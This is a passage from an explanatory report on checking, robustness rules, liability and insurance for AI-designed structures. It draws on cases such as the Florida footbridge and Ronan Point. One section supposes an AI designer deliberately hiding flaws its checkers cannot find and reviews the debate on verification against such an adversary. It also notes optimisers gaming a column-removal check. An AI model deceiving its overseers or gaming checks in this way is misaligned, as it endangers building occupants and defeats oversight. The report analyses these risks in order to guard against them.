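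The review was independent in the most visible ways, since a different company did it with different software, and there is no sign that the reviewer shared FIGG's mistakes about the joint. The review failed because he did not check the nodes, so m for errors there was 1, however good he was at finding errors elsewhere. The state's manual contributed to this because it listed what a review should cover but did not specifically require a check of every node. The investigators concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse and recommended adding it.

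FIGG chose the reviewer and negotiated the fee, which the contractor paid. A similar arrangement weakened product certification before the Grenfell fire. If the state had hired the reviewer from a pool funded by fees from all bridge projects, FIGG would have had no part in cutting the budget. Someone would also have had to review the decision to tighten the rods, which the investigators regarded as a design change that needed its own peer review.

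### When AI systems design and check

Using one copy of a language model to design a structure and another to review it is inexpensive, but many of their errors may have a common cause. If the model misreads a clause of the building code when it designs a beam, the second copy will probably misread it in the same way. Models from different companies may also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. If the designer and reviewer use the same physics software, a fault in it will give both the same wrong result.

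A better designer can lose almost all of its advantage if its checker shares its errors. Suppose an AI system makes serious errors in 0.5% of its designs, a quarter of the human rate in the earlier example, and that its checker shares 90% of those errors and misses a quarter of the rest. The remaining risk is 0.5% × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25), or 0.46%, almost the same as the 0.5% for the human designer with a fully independent checker. A fully independent checker would have reduced the AI system's risk to 0.125%.

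Officials can measure how often two systems miss the same errors. Suppose they plant 100 errors in a set of designs, and each system misses 25. If the systems were independent, they would miss about 6 of the same errors. If they miss 20 of the same errors, the second system adds very little protection against the first one's mistakes. Officials could require this test before accepting any pair of systems as designer and checker.

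In systems built from several AI agents, the designer and checker can also inherit the same error. One agent may misread the snow load in the site report and pass it to a second agent that designs the roof and a third that checks it. Samsami cites research finding that a substantial share of these systems' failures arise when one agent hands work to another, because the next agent treats the earlier error as established fact. The checker should therefore work out the loads from the original documents without seeing the designer's figures.

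The formulas above also assume that nobody chooses designs according to what the checker misses. Suppose a program produces 100 candidates for one building, and two have a serious fault that makes them the cheapest. If the developer submits them from cheapest to most expensive until one passes, a checker who misses a quarter of such faults will approve a faulty design 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²). A candidate chosen at random would be faulty and approved only 0.5% of the time. Aneha's record suggests that a person can exploit a weak check in a similar way over several years. An official can limit this by capping the number of submissions and changing the checks between them.

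Automated checking can cover much more of a design. The Florida reviewer left out the nodes and the construction stages because calculating them took too long, and software can do such work with little extra effort. AZoBuild's *Birmingham City University Automation Tool Cuts Structural Engineering Checks* (2026) describes a program that scans a digital building model for missing or unexpected connections. On a five-storey building with more than 18,000 connections, it cut a four-hour check to ten minutes. This task suits automation because it is narrow and the answer is easy to confirm. The program checks only the digital model, so it would not have found that the builders had left dowels out of the Finnish exhibition hall. A program that checks strength must run calculations, unlike the language model in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which judged buildings by their descriptions.

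### Human reviewers and fluent reports

Building departments that use AI to review plans usually intend to keep a person in charge of the decision. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it. Samsami reports that experiments over four decades have demonstrated this bias. It is stronger when checking takes effort or the output is complex, and both are true of structural calculations.

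Language models add the problem that a wrong answer reads as well as a right one. In tests that Samsami cites, general-purpose models gave false answers to 58–88% of direct questions about court cases. Commercial legal research tools, which look up the source text before answering, gave false answers to 17–33% of queries. Researchers published those results in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Failure rates on building codes are unknown because suppliers of construction software don't publish them.

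Long before language models, Japanese reviewers stopped asking how the results in printouts from approved programs were produced, because the printouts looked official. An AI report that ticks off every clause of the code would encourage the same response, particularly from an official with forty other applications waiting.

Experiments have found that people are less likely to accept automated advice uncritically when the procedure forces them to stop and think. A reviewer could estimate the forces in two or three critical members by hand and record them before opening the AI report. The department could also occasionally insert known errors into the reports and track how many each reviewer catches, to keep its estimate of m current.

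Reviewers also need to have learned to do design work themselves. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that firms may lose skills if AI takes over the tasks that graduates traditionally do. It suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves. If firms ignore this advice, fewer people will be able to check designs independently, even as the number of designs grows.

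### Review capacity as a number

Samsami argues that a rule requiring "human review" is meaningless unless it states how much output the reviewers can handle and how much they will receive. An auditor could then compare the two figures. Engineers can already make such estimates. When Japan was preparing a new licence for structural designers, JSCA, the national association of structural engineers, suggested about 10 designs a year as a suitable workload for each engineer. It estimated that about 5,500 licence holders would be needed, including about 500 full-time reviewers or academics who would not design.

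On those figures, 5,000 designers would produce 50,000 designs a year. If the other 500 reviewed every design, each would check 100 a year, or about two a week. A designer would spend roughly five weeks on a structure and the reviewer half a week. In practice the load was lighter. *構造判定センター 構造計算判定部*, an account by GBRC, one of the designated bodies, reports that forecasts ran as high as 70,000 second checks a year, but the actual number has stayed between 10,000 and 20,000.

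Suppose AI tools let each engineer complete 50 designs a year instead of 10. The same 500 reviewers would then have 250,000 designs to check, or 500 each, and could spend about half a working day on each. An authority could hire more reviewers, or let a queue build up as Japan did in 2007. It could also use software for the routine checks and have people fully recalculate a random sample plus every design outside the range of existing structures. The last option would work only if the authority published the sample size and did not reduce it when applications rose.

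The same arithmetic applies to a single project. In Florida the reviewer's time fell by 30% and the fee by 45%, but the scope of work in the contract stayed the same. If the state had required the reviewing firm to list the hours it would spend on members, nodes and construction stages, the absence of hours for the nodes would have been visible before anyone signed a certificate.

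## Structures that survive flaws nobody found

Some faults will get past any number of reviewers. Engineers therefore also try to make buildings robust, so that losing a part doesn't cause a collapse out of proportion to the damage. Britain made robustness a legal requirement after part of a London tower block collapsed in 1968.

### A gas leak on the eighteenth floor

Ronan Point was a two-month-old, 22-storey block of 110 flats in east London. Builders had assembled it from factory-made concrete panels, using a Danish system. BBC's *Ronan Point* reports that the technique needed little skilled labour and that the housing minister worried central government had "pushed" the design onto local councils. According to UNC Charlotte's *The Ronan Point Apartment Tower Case*, the system was not intended for buildings of more than six floors. The tower had no frame. Each wall panel stood on the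 one below, and bolts and mortar held the joints together.

On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor struck a match to light her stove and ignited gas from a leaking connection. The explosion pushed out the walls at the corner of the flat. Nothing else supported that corner of the storeys above, so it fell, and the impact broke the floors below one after another down to the ground. The collapse killed four people and injured seventeen.

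The explosion was small. The tenant survived with her hearing undamaged, which suggested a pressure below 70 kilopascals (kPa). Tests for the public inquiry indicated that about 19 kPa, roughly two tonnes per square metre, could have displaced the walls. Inside Housing reports that the inquiry's engineer, Alfred Pugsley, distrusted one laboratory's test and ordered a full-size one, and that the critical joint then failed at about 12 kPa.

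The inquiry found that, even without gas, a fire or a strong wind might have started the collapse. The designers had allowed for a wind of 100 km/h, although about 170 km/h was likely at that height once in sixty years. The tower still complied with the regulations, which were out of date for tall buildings and did not cover the loss of a wall.

### A rule that works whatever the cause

Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), written for the British government, describes the rule that followed in 1970. Designers of buildings with five or more storeys had to imagine removing any one column, beam or length of wall. The resulting failure had to stay within that storey and the ones directly above and below, and could cover no more than about 70 m² or 15% of the storey, whichever was smaller. If losing a member would do more damage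 than that, the member had to withstand a pressure of 34 kPa from any direction on top of its normal load.

According to Designing Buildings' *Disproportionate collapse*, the current version requires that after an accident a building "will not suffer collapse to an extent disproportionate to the cause". The area limit is now 100 m² or 15%, according to SteelConstruction.info's *Structural robustness*, and buildings above 15 storeys need their own risk assessment.

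The designer does not have to predict what removes the column. The same precaution limits the damage from a lorry, a missing bolt or a miscalculated joint, as long as the rest of the structure is sound. Ronan Point had a second problem that the precaution would not have covered, because the problem ran through the whole building. When workers dismantled the tower floor by floor in 1986, the architect Sam Webb reported that "not a single joint was correct". Some of the most heavily loaded joints, which people had lived above for 18 years, contained less than half the specified mortar.

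### Taking away a column on paper

A 12-metre steel beam rests on three columns 6 metres apart and carries the same floor as the living-room beam. Its largest bending moment occurs over the middle column and is again 95 kN·m. If the middle column disappears, the span doubles to 12 metres and the same load produces four times the moment, because the moment grows with the square of the span.

Engineers do reduce the load for this check, since an accident is unlikely to coincide with a full floor. Most codes count the permanent load in full and about a third of the variable load, which here gives 9 + 2 = 11 kN per metre. They then double the result because the column may vanish suddenly. As the floor drops a distance u, its weight F does work equal to F × u, while a springy beam of stiffness k absorbs only k × u² / 2. These become equal when:

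u = 2F / k

That is twice the sag that the same weight would cause if someone lowered it gently.

| Situation | Load per metre | Span | Largest bending moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal design | 21 kN | 6 m | 95 kN·m |
| Column removed slowly | 11 kN | 12 m | 198 kN·m |
| Column removed suddenly, beam allowed to bend permanently | 14–17 kN | 12 m | 257–297 kN·m |
| Column removed suddenly, beam stays springy | 22 kN | 12 m | 396 kN·m |

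The third row uses factors of 1.3 to 1.5, which Arup cites for beams that absorb energy by bending permanently. In every case the beam chosen for normal use would fail. A catalogue beam able to resist 396 kN·m weighs about twice as much per metre as the one chosen. Losing the middle column also reverses the moment at that point, so the load stretches the bottom of the beam instead of the top. A steel beam resists moments in either direction equally well, but a concrete beam may have little steel at the bottom there.

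Designers seldom rely on one beam. The floor slab, beams running the other way and solid walls can all share the load. Arup warns that this load sharing has declined as spans have grown from about 6 metres to 12 or more, connections have become lighter and open-plan offices have lost their masonry partitions. Optimised designs reduce it further.

### Ties and elements that must not fail

Ties take less design work because the designer skips the removal calculation and connects the floors, beams and columns strongly enough to resist a specified pull. Under the original British proposal of 1971, the floor in the example needs ties that can resist 90 kN. With the column gone, the beam would have to hang between the outer columns like a cable. To carry 11 kN per metre over 12 metres with a pull of 90 kN, it would have to sag by 11 × 144 / (8 × 90), or 2.2 metres.

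Few joints can turn that far without tearing. Arup cites an estimate by Byfield and Paramasivam that one common type of steel joint provides less than a fifth of the resistance needed to stop a collapse. Even so, framed buildings with ties generally survived the terrorist bombs of the 1990s in London and Manchester better than older buildings without ties. The newer buildings probably differed in other ways too, so nobody can say how much the ties helped.

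If losing a column would cause an unacceptable collapse, the column becomes a key element and must withstand a pressure of 34 kPa. On a column 0.3 metres wide and 3 metres high, that is about 31 kN. If a 3-metre width of wall is fixed to the column and pushes on it, the force rises to about 306 kN, the weight of 31 tonnes. The 34 kPa figure comes from the gas explosion at Ronan Point. The Institution of Structural Engineers objected in its *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969) that the ministry had taken the evidence on gas explosions too literally. Arup calls key elements a "cliff edge", because a force slightly larger than the design allows for causes the collapse that the designer could not accept.

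A program that minimises cost could meet the removal rule without making the building safer. It might replace each column with two thin ones side by side. The building would survive losing either one, but a lorry crash would destroy both. An official could prevent this by specifying a volume to remove, such as everything within two metres of a point, instead of a single member. This would also work for a branching shell, which has no columns to remove. The official could choose the points after the program has finished, making the removals a held-out check.

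### Can a checker keep up with a better designer?

If a designer understands a structure far better than its checkers do, it could leave flaws that they would never find. This could happen by accident, or on purpose if the designer were an AI system pursuing some aim of its own. How well checkers can cope depends partly on whether checking a design is easier than producing one.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution only seems easier than producing one because people think of problems whose answers happen to be easy to check. Sudoku, an example Wei gives in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. In contrast, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will. In *My AI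 Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that buyers do not notice many of the flaws in a refrigerator or a chair, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, replied that a checker does not have to settle every case. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is barely taller, an ordinary ruler can't confirm it, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who would look for a pile that only seems clearly tall enough. Christiano agreed that an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so other AI systems could do the searching. Jan Leike makes the same case in *Supervising AI on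 Hard Tasks*. Another commenter objected that confirming flaws one by one never shows that none remain.

Ronan Point partly supports both positions. Two days after the collapse, two senior staff of the National Building Agency calculated that the critical joint would fail at about 10 kPa. Confirming the weakness was quick, as Christiano would expect. But those who approved the tower had not asked how the joint would behave under such a pressure, which supports Wentworth's point that people may not know where to look. The missing mortar was even harder to find, because nobody could see it without taking the building apart. It is also far cheaper for Christiano's customer to send back a drawing than a finished tower.

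Robustness improves an inspector's chance of catching a fatal hidden flaw. Suppose an inspector opens 200 of a building's 1,000 joints at random. If one bad joint is enough to bring the building down, the inspector has a 20% chance of finding it. If the building can stand after losing any nine joints, a fatal design needs at least ten bad ones, and the inspector has about an 89% chance of finding at least one. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises a bad joint on sight and the designer doesn't know which joints the inspector will open.

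### Allowing only what people can check

One reply to Wentworth suggests that producing something can be easier than checking it because a designer can stay within forms they understand, whereas a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. An official can remove that disadvantage by restricting what may be submitted. Many websites do this by letting visitors format comments with a few simple codes instead of raw web code, which is hard to check for hidden harm.

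For buildings, the equivalent would be to accept only forms whose main forces an engineer can calculate by hand. In the column example, the simplest method, which assumes that the beam stays elastic, requires 396 kN·m, while the more realistic one requires at most 297. The structure therefore needs at least a third more strength so that a checker can follow the calculation. Such a rule would also exclude many of the shapes that people use optimisation programs to find. It would not have been enough at Ronan Point, where a hand calculation exposed the weak joint once somebody thought to do one.

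A second restriction would require joints that an inspector can open and look at, such as bolted plates behind removable covers. This requirement would have exposed the missing mortar, but the covers and removable fire protection cost money, and glued timber joints and printed concrete layers could not comply.

The official could also make the applicant responsible for explaining the design, and return it if a competent checker cannot follow the safety argument within a stated time. Phoenix already lets its reviewers reject product reports that take too long to read. Some safe designs would be returned, and a clear argument can still be wrong, so this works best alongside an independent calculation.

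Applying all of these limits to a whole building would lose much of the benefit of automated design. A sensible compromise is to apply them only to the columns, walls and joints whose failure would spread, and not to parts that can fail without bringing down others, such as a façade panel or a minor beam.

### When every part has the same flaw

The removal check assumes that the remaining members are as strong as the drawings show. For example, if four steel rods share a 100 kN load and each can carry 50 kN, one can break and the other three will hold, carrying 33 kN each. If corrosion has weakened all four to 30 kN, they still hold the load at 25 kN each, and nothing looks wrong. But when one breaks, the other three would have to carry 33 kN each, so they all fail.

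British schools have roofs with this kind of shared weakness. Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) is a light concrete full of air bubbles that builders used from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, mainly in roof and floor planks. Di Sarno and Albuhairi, in *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete*, describe it as weak and permeable, and say it bonds poorly to its steel. An alert by SCOSS, Britain's standing committee on structural safety, lists defects that investigators found in several cases, including steel at the wrong depth, too few crossbars to anchor it, and rust that spread quickly where roofs leaked. A plank's neighbours probably came from the same factory and are exposed to the same leaks, so they are poor back-ups if it fails.

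Local mistakes caused some failures. *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety newsletter 58* includes an engineer's account of a school roof that collapsed in 2017 after alterations left its planks with too little support at the ends. But such a mistake is more dangerous when every plank is already weak.

Inspection did not make up for the lack of redundancy. Surveyors had expected planks to sag and crack before failing, but *Identifying problematic RAAC planks* (Rushton, 2019) reports that recent investigation had shown a much more serious risk of sudden failure. The collapse that prompted the alert happened at a primary school in Kent in July 2018, according to the Built Environment Journal. In August 2023 a panel that inspectors had judged safe fell at another English school. The Conversation's *School concrete crisis* (2023) reports that more than a hundred schools closed fully or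 partly just before the new school year.

Automated design could spread a flaw to more structures. If a program may use only joints from a tested family, a defect that the tests missed will appear in every structure the program designs. Designers could reduce this risk by using a different material or type of joint for the back-up load path, but they would have to test both.

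## Liability and insurance

When the designer, the checker and the inspector all miss a fault, liability law determines who pays for the damage. The prospect of paying also gives firms a reason to be careful. But some faults stay hidden for decades, as those in the RAAC roofs did. By the time they are found, the firm at fault may have closed, or the time limit for suing it may have passed.

### Who pays when a roof falls

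Suppose the roof of a public library collapses under snow and injures a visitor. An engineering firm designed the roof with an AI program licensed from a software company. A contractor built the roof with joints from a factory, and the city's building official approved the plans.

The visitor can sue the engineer for negligence, but must show that the engineer took less care than a reasonably prudent engineer would have, and that this caused the collapse. The visitor needs no contract with the engineer. In *Beacon Residential v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that architects working for a developer also owed a duty of care to future homeowners. Naser (2025), in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, considers how such rules apply to machine learning. If a program underestimated how much loads vary, Naser expects a court to ask whether the engineer should have foreseen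 that weakness in its data. If a prudent engineer could have made the same mistake, the visitor may get nothing from the engineer.

The contractor promises the owner to build what the drawings show. If the crew left out bolts, the contractor has broken the contract, however careful it was otherwise. If the drawings were wrong, American contractors can usually rely on *United States v. Spearin* (1918), which puts the risk of faulty drawings on the owner who supplied them. The owner then has to seek compensation from the engineer. A company that both designs and builds cannot use this defense, so an owner who buys a robot-built house from such a company has a simpler claim.

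The factory faces strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product however careful it was. Naser traces the American rule to *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a California case about a power tool. American courts generally apply strict liability to products and negligence to professional services. The AI program has features of both, because the software company sells it to many firms and the engineer uses it to provide a service. Naser thinks the software company could face a product claim if a defect in the program led to an unsafe design. An engineering firm that adapted a model for its own projects would more likely face a malpractice claim. Courts have decided few cases about machine learning in engineering, so both predictions rest on analogy.

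Building officials usually pay nothing when a building they approved proves defective. The International Code Council's model code protects them from personal liability when they act in good faith and without malice. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991), the House of Lords held that an English council did not have to compensate a homeowner for the lost value of a house whose defective foundations it had approved. New Zealand's courts took the opposite view, which is one reason councils there paid for so many leaky homes. Protection from liability lets officials approve unfamiliar designs without risking their savings, but it also removes a financial reason to examine those designs closely.

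### Whether meeting the code is a defence

Violating the building code is strong evidence that an engineer was negligent. If a program designs a column with less than the required safety factor, and the engineer approves it because the program's reasoning seemed sound, Naser expects a court to find a breach of duty anyway. A contract may limit how much the engineer owes the client, but courts typically refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence.

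Complying with the code protects the engineer less when a program has trimmed every beam to the limit. Courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care but not proof, because a code sets a minimum and a prudent engineer may know of a danger that it omits. Ronan Point complied with its regulations and still partly collapsed. An engineer who knows that a program has trimmed the beams also knows that the good record of the code's formula comes from frames with strength to spare, and would find it hard to argue that the code check was enough.

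European product law has a similar imbalance. Courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Complying with the rules is a defence only if the maker proves that compliance caused the defect.

### What responsible charge requires

American engineers also answer to the state boards that license them. A licensed engineer may sign a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The boards' national council, NCEES, publishes a *Model Law* for states to adopt. The 2023 edition defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The August 2025 edition does not mention AI but, as Samsami reads it, also requires the engineer to be able to answer questions about the decisions made.

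Some state rules already contained similar requirements. Under the California Code of Regulations, a test of responsible charge is whether the engineer who signs can answer questions. The Washington Administrative Code's *Providing direct supervision* requires control over the decisions on which the analyses and judgments rest. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, calls for active involvement "from conception to completion". An engineer who first sees a design when it is finished would not meet that description.

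North Carolina Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* reports that engineers in North Carolina may now take responsible charge of work by subcontractors and others outside their own staff, provided they have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress.

The profession has since applied these principles to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) records that delegates from the licensing boards adopted a statement on AI at their annual meeting in August 2025. Under the statement, engineers keep ultimate responsibility, must check AI results independently before using them, and must not use AI to work outside their own competence. The Idaho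 Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors reprints the statement in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) but notes that it is not law in Idaho.

North Carolina's version is the most demanding. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved guidelines in July 2025 that require the engineer to oversee all the data that go into the program and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

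### Whether anyone can answer for an AI's design

Suppose an official reviewing the library roof asks the engineer about one of its slender branches. The engineer can easily check whether the branch can carry the snow by recalculating it with ordinary structural software. If the program kept a log, the engineer can also explain why the branch is 90 mm thick, for example because an 80 mm branch buckled. Explaining why the branch is there at all is harder. The answer may be that the program found no lighter arrangement, which gives the official no reason to trust the arrangement in any other respect. The hardest question is which dangers nobody considered. An engineer who chose the loads and limits can at least describe how they were chosen, but if the program chose them, perhaps nobody can.

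Washington's rule is useful here because it covers the decisions that the rest of the design depends on. An engineer could leave the dimensions to a program and still control the loads, the limits, the materials and the list of ways the roof might fail. Engineers already rely on structural software that few of them could reproduce, and no board treats that as a loss of responsible charge. They came to trust this software through decades of comparing its results with known solutions, and it gives the same answer each time for the same input. A language model may lack that record and may give different answers to the same input.

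Whether an optimised roof design can comply depends on what North Carolina means by reproducing the output. It can if the engineer only has to recalculate the stresses in the finished roof without AI. Almost no optimised design could comply if the engineer has to arrive at the same roof by other means, because no person can search thousands of shapes by hand. The board also wants engineers to be able to understand the results fully, so matching the stresses may not be enough.

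The floating wind-turbine foundation shows that people can sometimes answer for such a design. Yu and colleagues got through three rounds of expert questions with the help of their system's records. They argue that the engineer who submits a design should keep ultimate accountability, with the AI as a "computational collaborator", but they also hope that such systems will let smaller teams explore thousands of concepts. These aims conflict. Their team included experts on a very similar foundation. A small firm without that experience could generate the same hull but would struggle to answer the questions, so under the NCEES statement it should not take the job.

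Another weakness of holding only the signer responsible is that the signer may be unable to correct the program. Human reviewers also miss a good deal when the output is complex and arrives quickly. In a position statement, NSPE says that people who develop or deploy AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would extend responsibility to those who can fix the fault, but American law does not yet require it.

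### Software as a product in Europe

Europe has moved further towards making the software company pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the older rules still cover earlier products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

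A product is any movable thing, even after it becomes part of a building. Beams, steel joints and cladding panels therefore count as products, but the building itself and the engineer's work of designing it do not. National law continues to govern the design work.

The definition of a product expressly includes software and "digital manufacturing files", digital templates that let a machine make a movable item. If a faulty file makes a robot cut steel joints too thin, the company that produced the file commercially can be liable. Files for concrete printing are harder to classify. A panel printed in a factory is movable, but a wall printed in place arguably never is, so its file may not qualify as a product. The printer's control software is a product in both cases.

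The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A European engineering firm that writes its own design program could therefore be strictly liable for the program's defects, whereas Naser would expect an American firm to face a malpractice claim. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

If the library were in Europe, terms in the software licence could not reduce the injured visitor's compensation. The software company would owe the full amount even if the engineer had also been careless, though it could then try to recover a share from the engineer. Once the visitor had made a plausible case, the company would have to disclose relevant evidence, and the court would presume a defect if the company failed to do so. If technical complexity made a defect excessively difficult to prove, the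 court would presume one once the visitor showed that it was likely, and the company would have to rebut that presumption. Detailed records of how the program reached its design would help the company rebut it.

The city would gain much less, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used solely for professional purposes. Whether the city could recover the cost of a new library roof would therefore depend on contracts and national law.

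### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A maker escapes liability under the Directive by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it does not matter whether the maker's own staff knew of the defect. For example, the designers of some Dutch swimming pools specified a stainless steel before its unsuitability was commonly known. The supplier of such a steel would have to prove that the knowledge did not exist, and showing that few engineers had it would not be enough.

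The development-risks defence would rarely protect the maker of a design program if a held-out simulation could have exposed the fault, because anyone could have run the simulation. The defence is more likely to succeed when a structure fails through a mechanism that science had not yet recognised. New kinds of structure are the most likely to fail this way, so strict liability protects victims least where building officials also have the least evidence.

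Two provisions narrow this gap. The relevant period includes the time when the maker still controls the product, for instance because it can send software updates. A company that keeps updating a design program therefore cannot rely only on what people knew when it first sold the program. Member states may also deny the defence, either by keeping existing rules that do so, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or by introducing new ones for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it. A government could introduce such a rule for structural design software.

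### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act instead imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Samsami gives two reasons why structural design is outside that class. The entry for critical infrastructure is a closed list that names digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The entry also covers only safety components used in managing and operating these systems, so it would exclude design and inspection even if the list included bridges.

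Samsami illustrates the result with a contractor that buys five AI agents from one supplier for a bridge repair project. The agent that assigns workers to tasks is high-risk because it profiles individuals, but the agent that rates the bridge's condition is not. Naser had suggested that a model used on high-stakes projects might count as high-risk, but described the Act as a proposal. Samsami's reading is more reliable because it goes through the final list entry by entry.

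A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the main high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The delay does not affect a program that designs roofs, since those duties would not have applied to it.

American bridge inspection rules also do not mention software, but they require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. An AI system can therefore help to rate a bridge but cannot replace the team leader on site.

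### Insurers as regulators

French law makes builders, including architects and engineers, liable to the owner for ten years after the owner accepts the finished work. The owner does not have to prove fault, only that damage threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for its purpose. A builder can avoid liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause. A 1978 law requires builders to insure this liability and owners to buy a policy that pays for repairs straight away, before the insurers settle who is responsible.

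Because builders need this cover, insurers' conditions work much like regulation. Ordinary policies cover standard techniques, meaning those that are in recognised trade rules or have an accepted technical assessment. For any other technique, the insurer may charge more, demand evidence or refuse cover, unless the technique has a favourable ATEx.

A widely used design program can expose an insurer to many claims at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 buildings, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a serious design fault, should expect 0.1 claims on average. If a single program designed them all and any fault would be in every building, the average is still 0.1, but there is a one in 10,000 chance of 1,000 claims together. Ordinary premiums would not cover that loss. The insurer can limit how many buildings it covers from one program, charge more or exclude AI work.

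Naser expects that legal uncertainty may lead to higher premiums or exclusions that discourage engineering firms from experimenting. Under an exclusion, the engineer would still be liable, but an injured visitor would have to claim against the firm's own assets. Professional policies usually cover claims made during the current policy year, regardless of when the engineer did the work, so an exclusion added at renewal could also remove cover for earlier designs. A broadly worded exclusion could even apply to a roof designed by hand if AI had drafted the report.

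Naser recommends that engineers hold insurance that expressly addresses algorithmic errors. An insurer offering it would want to know which projects used which program. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises firms to tell clients what they use AI for, to be able to shut down an unsafe tool, and to trace projects in which its errors may have gone unnoticed. Records that make this tracing possible would also let an insurer count the buildings that may share a fault.

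### How long liability lasts

The Defective Premises Act 1972 requires builders and designers to make homes in England fit to live in. Owners used to have six years from completion to sue, but after the Grenfell fire, the Building Safety Act 2022 extended this period and revived claims that had already expired.

| Rule | Clock starts | Time to bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | When the product goes on the market or into service | 10 years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear |
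| French builders' liability | When the owner accepts the work | 10 years |
| English homes completed before 28 June 2022 | On completion | 30 years |
| English homes completed since then | On completion | 15 years |

Under the old English rule, the right to sue over a block of flats finished in 1995 ended in 2001, but the new Act revived it until 2025. These periods apply only to homes. The owner of an English office building mostly relies on contracts, which allow six years to sue, or twelve if the parties signed them as a deed.

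The European limit is the least suited to buildings. Its ten years run from the sale of the joint or the software, so they start before the building is finished. Within that period, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Ronan Point's missing mortar was discovered after 18 years, and the Silver Bridge stood for about 40 before it collapsed. By then, most owners and victims could no longer have used European product liability or the French guarantee.

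Extending limitation periods retroactively cannot improve the design of a block finished in 1995, so the revived claims mainly shift repair costs from residents to companies. Many of those companies no longer exist, and the rest may have no insurance for claims they thought had expired.

### Whether liability can replace prior approval

One argument for relying on liability instead of permits is that a designer knows more about a structure than any official can. A firm that must pay for every collapse has a reason to look for dangers that no code lists, such as a program removing drainage cavities or spare strength. Officials would not have to understand the program, and safe but unusual designs would not have to wait for a permit.

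The argument depends on firms being able to pay, and to pay soon. Suppose a developer uses a program to find a way to save $200,000 by removing steel that no check requires. Removing it raises the chance of a collapse by one in 1,000, and a collapse would do $300 million of harm. The extra risk costs society $300,000 on average, so the steel should stay. But a developer whose assets and insurance total $20 million can lose no more than that, so the extra risk costs it only $20,000 on average, and removing the steel is profitable.

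Delay weakens the incentive even for a firm that could pay in full. If the collapse comes after 30 years and the firm discounts future costs at 5% a year, the $300,000 is equivalent to about $69,000 today, well below the saving. If the time limit for claims is 15 years, the firm can ignore the $300,000.

These problems are common in construction. The contractor on the Florida footbridge filed for bankruptcy within a year of the collapse. In New Zealand, much of the repair bill fell on owners, councils and taxpayers. The European Directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist. Such a scheme helps the victim but does not make the insolvent company more careful.

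Compulsory insurance solves part of this problem, because an insurer with enough capital must pay even if the builder cannot. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new kind of structure has none. The French solution is to ask for a technical assessment first, which is in effect prior approval. An insurer whose cover ends after ten years also has little reason to care about a crack that will take forty years to grow.

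Damages cannot compensate the dead. The firms behind the combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower risked being sued for negligence throughout the refurbishment, but that did not deter them. Prior approval failed there too, so the fire does not show that permits are sufficient, but it is a strong reason to keep them for buildings where one mistake can kill many people. Relying on liability alone is much easier to defend for a garden shed or an unoccupied farm store, where the likely loss is small and the owner can afford it.

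Lawsuits give access to evidence that permits do not. American courts can order a company to hand over source code and validation studies, and European rules can require disclosure of trade secrets under conditions that protect them. EU member states must publish final appeal judgments in product liability cases, and the European Commission will keep a public database of them. Private settlements will not appear there, so an official who wants to learn from a program's failures would need the power to require reports directly.

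## Staged approval and monitoring of a first-of-its-kind structure

A permit can limit who uses a structure and for how long, and it can include a duty to report problems. Regulators can use these conditions to build a track record for a new kind of structure. They allow limited use at first, monitor it, and widen the permission if the results are good. Amsterdam tried the first steps with a 3D-printed steel footbridge. For tall timber buildings, American code writers used fire tests instead of a trial period.

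### A printed steel bridge with a two-year permit

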